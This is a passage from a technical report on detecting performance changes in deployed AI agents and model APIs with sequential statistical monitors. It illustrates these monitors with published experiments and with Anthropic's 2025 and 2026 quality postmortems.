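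A better prediction is the probability of an error given the judge's verdict. In normal operation, 47% of the tasks the example judge flags are real errors, and 2.4% of the tasks it passes are too. The difference, 0.45, equals the best weight, so using these probabilities as predictions sets the weight automatically.

The table shows how much this matters for a rise from 10% to 20%, with 1,000 tasks and 20 random checks a day. A new gambler joins every 50 tasks, so a threshold of 10,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 500 days. The delays come from the simple formula, using a bet of 0.01 for raw verdicts and 0.02 for probabilities.

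| Evidence | Delay |
|---|---|
| Checked labels alone | 10.4 days |
| Checked labels and raw verdicts | about 15 days |
| Checked labels and error probabilities | about 8 days |

Used carelessly, the judge makes detection slower. Used well, it saves more than two days.

Csillag and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts forest types from map data. A second model predicted whether each answer was wrong, and they retrained it whenever a new label arrived. In one experiment, errors gradually became more common and only 0.5% of cases had true labels. The prediction-powered test raised an alarm much sooner than a test that used the same labels without predictions. A test that treated the predictions as true labels was even faster, but it raised a false alarm, before the error rate had passed the limit. In another experiment, the prediction-powered detector found a sudden change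 that the labels-only detector missed. These results come from plots of individual streams, so they show that the method can work but not how much time it usually saves.

### Monitors that use no checked labels

Some methods need checked labels only before launch. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors. The method uses labeled data to choose a cutoff and flags cases whose estimated error is above it. After launch, it tracks the share of flagged cases and subtracts the share of false flags found during calibration. The difference is a lower bound on the share of real errors, provided false flags have not become more common.

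In the running example, wrongly flagged successes make up 9% of tasks, so the bound is the flag rate minus nine points:

| What happens | True error rate | Flag rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 10% | 17% | 8% |
| Errors double | 20% | 24% | 15% |
| Specificity falls to 0.8 | 10% | 26% | 17% |
| Errors double, sensitivity falls to 0.45 | 20% | 17% | 8% |

With an alarm limit of 12%, the monitor detects the doubling in the second row. In the third row, false flags rise from 9% to 18% of tasks, which breaks the assumption and causes a false alarm. In the last row, the assumption holds, but the bound is so loose that the monitor misses the failure. The false-alarm guarantee therefore depends on a condition that a change in the judge can easily break, and it does not cover missed failures.

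Amoukou and colleagues tested their method on artificial shifts in four datasets. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Treating the estimated errors as real ones detected 67%, and 41% of those alarms were false. Natural shifts were harder to detect. When they trained income models on census data from one US state and applied them to other states and years, the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts, though 2% of its alarms were false.

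*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own uncertainty instead of a separate error estimator. It studies image classifiers that keep adapting to new data after release. Its assumption is weaker because it allows false flags to become more common, as long as the increase is no larger than the share of tasks where the monitor misses an error. For pass or fail results, this amounts to assuming that the lower bound does not exceed the true error rate. The fall in specificity breaks this assumption too, since false flags rise by nine points and missed errors make up only 2% of tasks.

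The assumption held for most of their tests on self-adjusting models, and the monitor detected a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer every time. But the assumption failed throughout a test in which a fixed model received very noisy images. Amoukou and colleagues' stricter assumption failed in a test where the noise gradually increased. Most deployed agents are more like the fixed model, because their weights do not change with each request. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires labels from live traffic, which a label-free monitor does not have.

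These monitors can also be slow to raise an alarm because both track the running risk. In one of PPRM's image tests, the true risk crossed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm around step 760, and a monitor using only the checked labels raised one around step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' method raised none during the test. They suggest using an ARL guarantee to shorten the delay.

PPRM can also use this label-free bound at steps with no checked labels, but it then needs the same assumption. A team that checks few tasks can avoid the assumption by making each step longer. For example, it can treat every 50 tasks as one step and check one of them at random, so that each step has a checked label.

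## Experiments in which the time of the change is known

To measure detection delay, an experimenter has to know when the change happened. The experimenter can plant the change, as in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, where harder questions began at step 200, or use records from before and after a dated event, such as a software update. Either way, the experimenter can run many streams, count the observations between the change and each alarm, and compare detectors at the same ARL. The ARLs have to match because any detector gets faster if it is allowed more false alarms.

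These experiments cannot show how often deployed agents change. The experimenter chooses the size of a planted change, and the change is usually abrupt, which makes it easier to detect than many natural changes. Amoukou and colleagues' monitor, for example, missed a much larger share of natural shifts than of artificial ones. An update with a known date has a realistic size, but it is a single event, and other things may have changed in the same weeks.

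### A detector that learns what to look for

An error chart detects only what its score records. With text or images, nobody can list in advance everything that might change, so Zhou and colleagues built a detector that picks its own score as the data arrive. It uses the same betting game as an e-detector. Before each observation, a bettor proposes a score between 0 and 1 that should be higher after the change than before it. The statistic is then

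*M*ₙ = (1 + *M*ₙ₋₁) × (1 + λ × (score of the new observation − average score in the calibration set)), starting from *M*₀ = 0.

The calibration set is a sample collected before monitoring starts. The experiments used the Shiryaev–Roberts update with an estimated baseline instead of a known one, and the bet λ was 0.5 in all of them.

The bettor can change the score at every step using everything seen so far in the stream, but it must choose the score before the new observation arrives and must never use the calibration set. If it used that set, it could pick a score that happened to be low there, and ordinary observations would then look like a change.

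Because the baseline is estimated, a threshold of 10,000 guarantees an ARL of 10,000 only in the limit of a very large calibration set. Zhou and colleagues therefore call their method an asymptotic e-detector. They tested smaller calibration sets on 2,000 simulated streams per setting, all without a change. The ARL exceeded its target in every setting except the one with 10 calibration observations and a target of 10,000. They used 30 calibration observations in their other experiments.

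That result is an average over many calibration sets, and an individual team could do much worse. If a team applies the method to a plain error score, 30 tasks are too few to calibrate a chart with a long ARL. An agent with a 10% error rate has a 41% chance of making at most two errors in 30 tasks, which puts the estimated baseline at 6.7% or lower. With λ = 0.5, the statistic then tends to grow even though the agent hasn't changed, and it passes 10,000 within about 1,200 tasks. The average ARL can still be above 10,000, because calibration sets with more errors give extremely long runs before a false alarm.

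### Restaurant reviews and bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues compared several bettors. The simplest converts each text or image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then estimates where the stream changed, trains a classifier to tell later observations from earlier ones, and uses the classifier's output as the score. Another bettor does the same with a smaller set of features extracted from the embedding.

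The most elaborate bettor uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to look for changes that people can understand:

1. The model lists key phrases for each observation.
2. Software groups the phrases into topics and finds the topics whose frequency has changed most.
3. The model turns these topics into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere.
4. The model answers each question for every past observation, and a classifier trained on the answers provides the score.

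An ensemble averaged the statistics of this concept bettor and the embedding bettor. The comparison also included fixed monitors, which score every observation by the same rule. One measured how far each observation was from a typical one, and another measured how closely each observation matched a written description of the true change. An "oracle" monitor was given the actual average difference between the old and new embeddings.

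In the first test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The concept bettor was the fastest adaptive method at detecting the change and only slightly slower than the oracle, and the ensemble came next. Surprisingly, the fixed monitor was slow even though it was given a written description of the true change, apparently because the description did not translate well into a direction in the embedding.

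The second test used photographs of seabirds. In one set of streams, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and in another, the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The ensemble detected the change fastest in both, followed by the concept bettor. For white crowns, all the adaptive methods had similar delays, much shorter than those of the fixed monitors.

Most teams would want to detect changes much smaller than these. Measured by KL divergence, one correctly labeled observation in the ambiance test provides about 7 times as much evidence as one task does when an agent's error rate rises from 10% to 20%. In the white-crown test, it provides about 22 times as much. The experiments show that learning the score can work better than fixing it in advance, but they do not show how well the method detects small changes.

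The concept bettor also depends on a language model, which must stay fixed during monitoring for the same reason a judge must. Running the concept bettor is fairly cheap, with a median cost between $1.64 and $3.42 for a stream of reviews or photographs.

### A hospital's note-writing system

The third test used a real update to an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco. The scribe drafts clinical notes, which doctors edit and sign. On February 25, 2026, the vendor updated the model to improve its rheumatology notes, but disclosed little more than the date. Zhou and colleagues took 300 rheumatology notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. Each observation was the set of differences between the draft and the signed note.

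The adaptive monitors were again much faster than the fixed ones, but this time the embedding bettor and the ensemble led. The update had changed the structure of the whole draft, and embeddings are good at detecting broad changes. The concept bettor was slower, but its questions helped explain what had changed. Zhou and colleagues grouped the 72 questions that were active at the end of 18 streams:

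| Subject of the question | Number of questions | Average share of notes with a "yes" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded content in the draft, or its removal | 46 | 79% | 60% |
| Missing or wrong clinical details, or their correction | 21 | 56% | 61% |
| Missing or wrong non-clinical details, or their correction | 5 | 51% | 67% |

Many of the rheumatologists said that the update had improved the structure of the notes, cut unnecessary information and made the medication details more precise. The alarm had therefore correctly detected a change, but much of that change was an improvement. A team that automatically rolled back the model after every alarm would have lost these improvements.

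The lower rows of the table are less reassuring, because doctors seem to have corrected details somewhat more often after the update. This may not be a real deterioration, since the bettor selects questions whose answers have changed, which exaggerates the differences, and individual questions gave conflicting results. On one question, the share of drafts with missing or incorrect medication, treatment or procedure details fell from 59% to 43%, while on another, the share of notes with corrections of inaccurate information rose from 54% to 74%.

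Doctors may remove less text because the drafts are better, or because they have started to trust the scribe and read less carefully. To tell which, an expert would have to check a random sample of drafts from both periods without knowing which period each draft came from.

The test was also easier than live monitoring because each stream drew notes from the two periods without keeping their original order, which removed any gradual drift within a period. In live use, such drift could cause false alarms.

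### Daily performance of a mammography model

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, tested CUSUM on a model that looks for cancer in mammograms. They used exams from 12,800 patients without cancer and monitored the model's specificity, the share of these exams that it correctly classified as cancer-free. Each simulation covered 120 days, with 100 exams a day. After day 60, they applied a noise-removing filter to the images, as a clinic might do without telling the model's developer. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different random selections of exams.

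The filter raised the specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%. The chart had one sum for rises and another for falls. Each day, the sum for rises added the amount by which specificity exceeded the baseline, minus an allowance. The allowance and the alarm threshold are in standard deviations of the daily specificity:

| Allowance | Alarm threshold | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
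| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 days | about 15,000 days |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 days | no false alarms observed |

With the smaller allowance, raising the threshold from 4 to 5 made false alarms about a third as frequent and added only one day to the delay. The larger false-alarm figures are uncertain. Together, the runs contained at most 60,000 days without a change, so the estimate of 15,000 days between false alarms is based on about four of them.

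This change also looked like an improvement, but the test included no patients with cancer, so it cannot show whether the model got better. Even a filter that hides small tumors could lead the model to classify more healthy patients as cancer-free. Prathapan and colleagues chose specificity because cancers were too rare in the screening data to give enough independent cases. Monitoring an agent has the same problem if the tasks that are easy to check differ from those where failure matters most.

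They also simulated a smaller drop in a daily performance score, from 0.86 to 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.05. An allowance of 0.6 standard deviations and a threshold of 5 gave an average delay of 37 days, with a false alarm about every 1,250 days. An allowance of 1 and a threshold of 4 gave an average delay of 184 days, with a false alarm about every 8,200 days. The longer time between false alarms explains only part of the extra delay. The drop was 0.6 standard deviations, which is less than the allowance of 1, so the sum still tended to fall after the change.

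### Probing the model behind an API

A team that uses a provider's model can also test that model directly, without waiting for its agent's results. It can ask the model benchmark questions, but asking enough of them every hour is expensive. The log-probability method that Chauvin and colleagues used on 189 live endpoints is far cheaper, because each request sends the letter "x" and needs only one token (a word or part of a word) in reply.

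The token probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because the server processes other requests in the same batch. The method therefore averages them over several replies from each period and measures the gap between the averages. It then shuffles the replies between periods many times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

To test the method on known changes, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open-weight models. They trained some copies further for between 1 and 512 steps, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. The AUC in this table is the chance that an altered model gets a higher change score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

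| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning at around a thousandth of the cost of the alternatives. It could also reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra test could do so only when about one in 16 was removed.

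A high AUC does not guarantee a long ARL. Hourly checks add up to 8,760 tests a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per test would produce about 88 false alarms a year on each endpoint. For the live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule, requiring the gap to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still could not measure the rule's accuracy, because nobody outside the providers knew when the models had changed. They asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

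*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's replies, not its log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned. The method relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely token, so most prompts give the same reply every time, even after a small change to the weights. On a border input, tiny numerical fluctuations decide which of the two tokens the model picks, and a small change to the weights is enough to make it pick the same one every time.

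The method has three steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each and keep those that give different replies.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to record the normal mix of replies.
3. At each later check, send each prompt three times and compare the replies with the recorded mix.

Several prompts are necessary because an unchanged model with two equally likely replies has a one-in-four chance of giving the same reply three times in a row. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is about 0.1%.

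On a larger set of altered models, the method had an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At that price, the best other method that also used only replies had an AUC of 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, the new method's AUC was 0.87. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues then checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the host Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model.

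A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit for this case. Legitimate changes in settings tend to make all replies somewhat more or less typical of the advertised model, while partial substitution adds individual replies that are very atypical of it. The audit first adjusts for the general shift and then counts the remaining outliers. In tests, it controlled false alarms across honest providers with different settings and still detected substitution when it affected few requests.

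### Why a changed model need not mean a worse agent

There is no correct reply to the letter "x", so a probe that sends it can measure how much a model has changed but not whether it has become worse. New hardware, a safety fix and a damaging loss of precision can all trigger the same alarm. The experiments with altered models tested how sensitive such probes are to changes in the weights, not how well they predict task failures.

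Provider metadata has the same limitation. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 readings of OpenAI's "system fingerprint", a field that gives information about the configuration behind a reply, for six model names over two months. They concluded that no name, not even a dated version, referred to a stable enough configuration. Yet log-probability tracking had found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. One plausible explanation is that many configuration changes barely affect the output, though the two studies may have covered different models and dates.

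A probe can also miss a real deterioration, because it does not test the agent's own instructions, its tools or the requests it receives. A one-token probe does not detect a change that appears only later in a reply, such as a new limit on length.

Probes are therefore best used to decide when to test the agent itself. An alarm gives an approximate date for the change, so the team can compare the agent's results on a fixed set of tasks before and after that date. The team has to run these tasks before any alarm, because the old model may no longer be available afterward.

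### Alarms within a single run

Other monitors apply sequential tests to the steps of a single run, so that the operator can stop or repair the run while it is still going. A chart of finished tasks does not allow this. For these monitors, a false alarm is an alarm in a run that would have succeeded, and the delay is the number of steps between the mistake and the alarm.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built such a monitor from records of each step, including its text, the tools used and the time taken. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step, and a CUSUM adds up the prediction errors. The alarm threshold is set so that about 5% of healthy runs exceed it. Dubey's data comprised 2,823 runs, many with a failure injected at a known step. Detection varied widely across nine sets of runs with real agents:

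| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48–100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Abrupt drift away from the goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Garbled tool results | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

CUSUM's advantage was larger when more of the run remained after the failure began. The CUSUM monitor detected 9 percentage points more failures than a simpler detector that did not use earlier steps when at most three steps remained, and 40 points more when at least nine remained. In an outside dataset, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their start. On that dataset, the monitor detected only 4.8% of failures with a false-alarm budget of 5%, about as many as flagging runs at random would.

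The monitor also had to be recalibrated for each model. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs and ranked runs little better than chance. After recalibration on the new model, its AUC was 0.885. An unannounced model update could therefore make these alarms useless when they are needed. Xie argues more generally that after a detected change, old calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt.

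Natural failures were harder to detect than injected ones. Of the 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed. Seven stopped without an answer, and a five-line program that checked whether the final step was complete caught all seven. Three others contained invented counts, and the monitor caught one of the three. Even with a baseline from similar runs, the monitor raised alarms in 36% of healthy runs.

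Fixed rules worked better than the monitor on tasks whose answers a program could check. One rule recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results it had received. It caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11. Adding a second rule, which checked that the agent had made every required tool call, increased the share caught to 96%. Dubey had written the rules after studying failures in these runs, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93% of failures, again without a false alarm. Many agent tasks have no total to recalculate, so these figures don't apply to agents in general.

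*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a verifier, a model that scores each step for how likely the run is to succeed. The method uses past runs with known outcomes to learn a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. It updates this ratio at every step. The alarm threshold is set from the highest ratio reached in each of a set of successful runs. With high probability over the choice of these runs, the chance of ever flagging a successful run then stays below the chosen limit, however long the run is. With the paper's recommended settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold.

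On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the limit on the share of successful runs flagged was 40%. The method flagged 31% of successful runs and 78% of failing ones. Using the verifier's scores directly flagged 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones, which is above the limit. On a set of math problems with a 30% limit, the method took an average of 5.5 steps to flag a failing run, compared with at least 6.8 for every alternative. Stopping flagged runs early on the math problems saved 16% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because some of those runs would have succeeded.

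### Why one run says little about the agent

A single long run rarely contains enough evidence to show that an agent has become less accurate. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested this with 100-turn conversations in which models had to track quantities such as budgets and stock. Every turn had an exact answer, and in some conversations the questions became harder or easier at scheduled turns.

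The scheduled changes were hard to study because accuracy had already collapsed. It fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never got harder, so a detector had no period of normal performance to use as a baseline. Signals that can be computed without the correct answer were misleading. For GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell from 61% to 8% while the text similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The share of repeated replies that gave the same answer fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was lost.

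Replacing the conversation history with a verified summary of the current quantities prevented the collapse, so Şenol could test detectors on the scheduled changes alone. With rules fixed in advance, a CUSUM on accuracy detected only 6 of 18 changes for one model and 1 of 18 for another. Simulations showed how much pooling several conversations would help, starting from 80% accuracy and aiming to detect 80% of drops within 33 turns:

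| Conversations pooled at each turn | Smallest drop detected |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 50 percentage points |
| 6 | about 20 points |
| 18 | about 10 points |

The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30 points. When Şenol pooled six real conversations at a time, CUSUM detected all three types of scheduled change in both models. It also raised a false alarm in one of the four pools without a change, but four pools are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

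A chart across runs can use the alarms raised within runs, but they are a poor substitute for true results. Suppose an agent with a 10% error rate has a monitor with E-valuator's detection rates on HotpotQA. In 1,000 runs, the monitor flags 78 of the 100 failures and 279 of the 900 successes, 357 runs in total. If the error rate doubles, it flags 156 of the 200 failures and 248 of the 800 successes, 404 in total. By the simple formula with an ARL of 10,000, a chart of these flags would take about 1,950 tasks to detect the change, compared with 207 for a chart of true results.

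A stricter limit reduces false flags but does not make them rare. With a 5% limit on false alarms and 500 tasks a day, of which 450 would succeed, the monitor could still flag about 22 successful runs every day. That is acceptable if a flag triggers an automatic retry, but not if an engineer has to respond to each one. A chart across runs with an ARL of 10,000 tasks gives one false alarm every 20 days on average.

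Stopping flagged runs also changes which results reach the chart. In the HotpotQA example, only 643 of the 1,000 runs would finish, and 22 of those would fail, so the error rate among finished runs would be 3.4% instead of 10%. After the overall error rate doubled to 20%, the rate among finished runs would be 7.4%. A team that adds a within-run monitor therefore needs a new baseline for its chart of finished tasks and a separate count of the runs the monitor stops.

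## What failures in deployed agents show

No one sets the change-point in a live agent in advance, so the best evidence about real failures comes from companies that traced a fault afterward and published its dates. Anthropic has done this at least twice for its Claude models, in September 2025 and April 2026. Both times, users complained before the company's own tests detected a problem.

### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

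Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and early September 2025. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but the company could not distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults.

The first began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29 a routine change in load balancing sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who reached the wrong server was likely to stay on it for follow-up messages, so the problem was concentrated among a minority of users.

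The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic introduced a bad setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word or a program an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the setting back on September 2.

The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, also deployed in late August, which exposed a bug in the compiler for the same chips. The bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, and engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behavior changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. The postmortem doesn't give the share of traffic affected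 by the second and third faults.

Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. These evaluations did not detect the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms.

A chart of all traffic could have missed the first fault simply because most requests were unaffected. Suppose misrouted requests failed 20% of the time instead of 10%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate would rise from 10% to 10.08%, and even in the worst hour it would reach only 11.6%. A slice chart for each type of server would need about 113 results from the affected servers to detect the fault, or about 14,000 requests overall, a small number for a service with millions of users. But the company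 would have to score live results and record which server produced each one.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on its production systems, where routing errors occur. It also began building tools to investigate user reports without weakening privacy.

### Three product changes in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes failures in Claude Code and two related products. This time the faults were in the software around the models and the API, which themselves worked normally.

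| Change | In effect | Why tests or staff missed the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Internal tests had shown only a slight loss of quality |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Prompt instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | The evaluations run before release showed no loss |

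The first change lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. Anthropic told users about the change in a dialog box, but they soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic eventually reversed the change. A change-point detector would have added little, because Anthropic knew the date of the change and had already measured a small loss in performance, but had misjudged how much users would mind.

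The second change was a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to save money. Instead it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that the agent forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trials by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

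Test tasks that each start in a new session could not have detected this bug, however many were run, because none of those sessions would sit idle for an hour. Each deletion also made the next request miss the cache, the store of already processed text that makes repeated requests cheaper. Anthropic believes this explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Counting cache misses requires no labels, and a chart of them for resumed sessions might have shown an increase within a day.

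The third change added a prompt instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a loss in performance. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing prompt lines one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the instruction in place.

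If that means three percentage points, a team would need about 4,300 independent tasks for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 58% to 55% at the 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number, but a team could still easily miss the drop with a small or narrow test set.

The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Staff had partly been using a different build from the public one, and the company now wants more of them to use the public build. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to release changes gradually, with longer trial periods, if they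 might make the agent less capable.

### An audit of one user's logs

The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD. In April 2026 she opened a GitHub issue in which she called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and Fortune (2026) quoted her in its report on the backlash. The issue included a long analysis that Claude Opus 4.6 had written from session logs. The engineer Ben Vanik posted a version with the same counts, titled *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1.

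| Measure | Jan 30 to Feb 12 | Feb 13 to Mar 7 | Mar 8 to Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The audit attributes the decline to reduced reasoning. It estimates that the typical length of the model's reasoning had fallen by 67% by late February, and links the worst period to a March rollout that hid reasoning from users.

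Anthropic's account partly supports the audit. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the rollout changed only how the reasoning was displayed, which undercuts the audit's main explanation. But he confirmed two changes to the reasoning itself. Opus 4.6 launched on February 9 with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason, and Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium in early March.

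The number of files read per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first fault in Anthropic's April account. The new model and adaptive thinking fit that timing better. In a later comment, Cherny described five transcripts from another user who had set effort to high. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was assigning too little reasoning to some turns. The April account does not mention this cause.

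The audit has its own weaknesses. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March, across more projects, so the work changed along with the agent. Most of January's logs were gone. The count of phrases such as "should I continue?" rose from zero to 173, but the user had chosen which phrases to count from incidents in the bad period, which exaggerates the contrast.

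A new model can also change an agent's behavior without making it worse. In *Claude Code EAP Report*, Christie (2026) compared Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 over 2,837 of his own tasks. Opus 4.6 made 44% more tool calls per task and wrote about two and a half times as much. Of 529 overall comparisons, only 21 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Without the correction, a 5% threshold would produce about 26 significant results by chance.

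Still, logs like these could give an early warning. For a rise from 6.2% to 24.2% in the share of edits made to unread files, the simple formula gives a delay of about 55 edits at an ARL of 10,000 edits. The user's agents were making roughly 600 edits a day. Edits within a session are correlated, so a calibrated chart would be slower, but an alarm within days seems realistic. The alarm would be a reason to check a random sample of finished tasks, since editing a file without reading it is not itself an error.

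### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

A similar argument about behavior and ability followed a 2023 study of ChatGPT. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* explains that they wanted to show that results had shifted on certain tasks and did not try to measure overall performance.

One task was to say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while DW reported that GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that couldn't identify primes would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime". When the researchers added numbers that were not prime, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, so the objection explained much of the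 original drop but apparently not all of it.

The coding test raised the same problem. It ran each program exactly as the model returned it and counted the program as a failure if it did not run. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, so a program could fail even if the code was just as good. But a customer whose software ran the output directly would have seen a sudden failure, and an operator needs to detect that kind of change.

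OpenAI acknowledged at the time that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The study compared only two dates, so it could not show when between March and June the changes happened or how quickly a monitor would have found them.

### A daily test of 50 programming tasks

The independent site MarginLab runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes this benchmark as a harder successor to SWE-bench, with 731 public problems in four programming languages. MarginLab uses the same command-line program that customers use, so its results can reflect changes in the prompt and default settings as well as in the model.

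In late January 2026 the site reported a significant decline. The pass rate over 655 runs in the preceding month was 54%, compared with a baseline of 58%. Anthropic staff then said that a fault had been introduced into Claude Code's harness on January 26 and that they had rolled it back on January 28.

A three-day fault does not easily explain a four-point drop in the monthly average, so this is not a confirmed detection. Three days of testing provide about 150 runs. To lower the average of 655 runs by four points, the fault would have had to cause about 26 extra failures in those 150, cutting the pass rate on those days from 58% to around 40%. If it had lowered the pass rate by only four points on those days, the monthly average would have fallen by less than one point.

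The drop could plausibly be due to chance. A drop of four points in 655 runs has a p-value of about 0.04 if the 58% baseline is exact. If the baseline came from a sample of the same size, the p-value is about 0.14, which is not significant by the usual standard. MarginLab also tests daily, weekly and monthly results for significance. At the 5% level, the daily tests alone would give about 18 false positives a year, half of them apparent declines, and the weekly and monthly tests would add more. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* found that correcting for multiple tests with the Bonferroni method reduced the false alarms of several common drift detectors, but often made them miss more real changes.

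The daily result is also too noisy to reveal any but large faults. For a later version of the tracker, *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the change needed for statistical significance as 13.8 points with 50 runs, 4.8 with 350 and 2.3 with 1,400. A weekly result, based on 350 runs, can therefore reveal a drop of about five points if it lasts all week. A shorter fault is averaged with good days, which makes the measured drop smaller.

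CUSUM avoids fixed windows, but it cannot get around the shortage of data. A fall in the pass rate from 58% to 54% is a rise in the error rate from 42% to 46%, which has a KL divergence of only 0.0033 per task. One false alarm a year means an ARL of 365 × 50 = 18,250 tasks. The simple formula then gives

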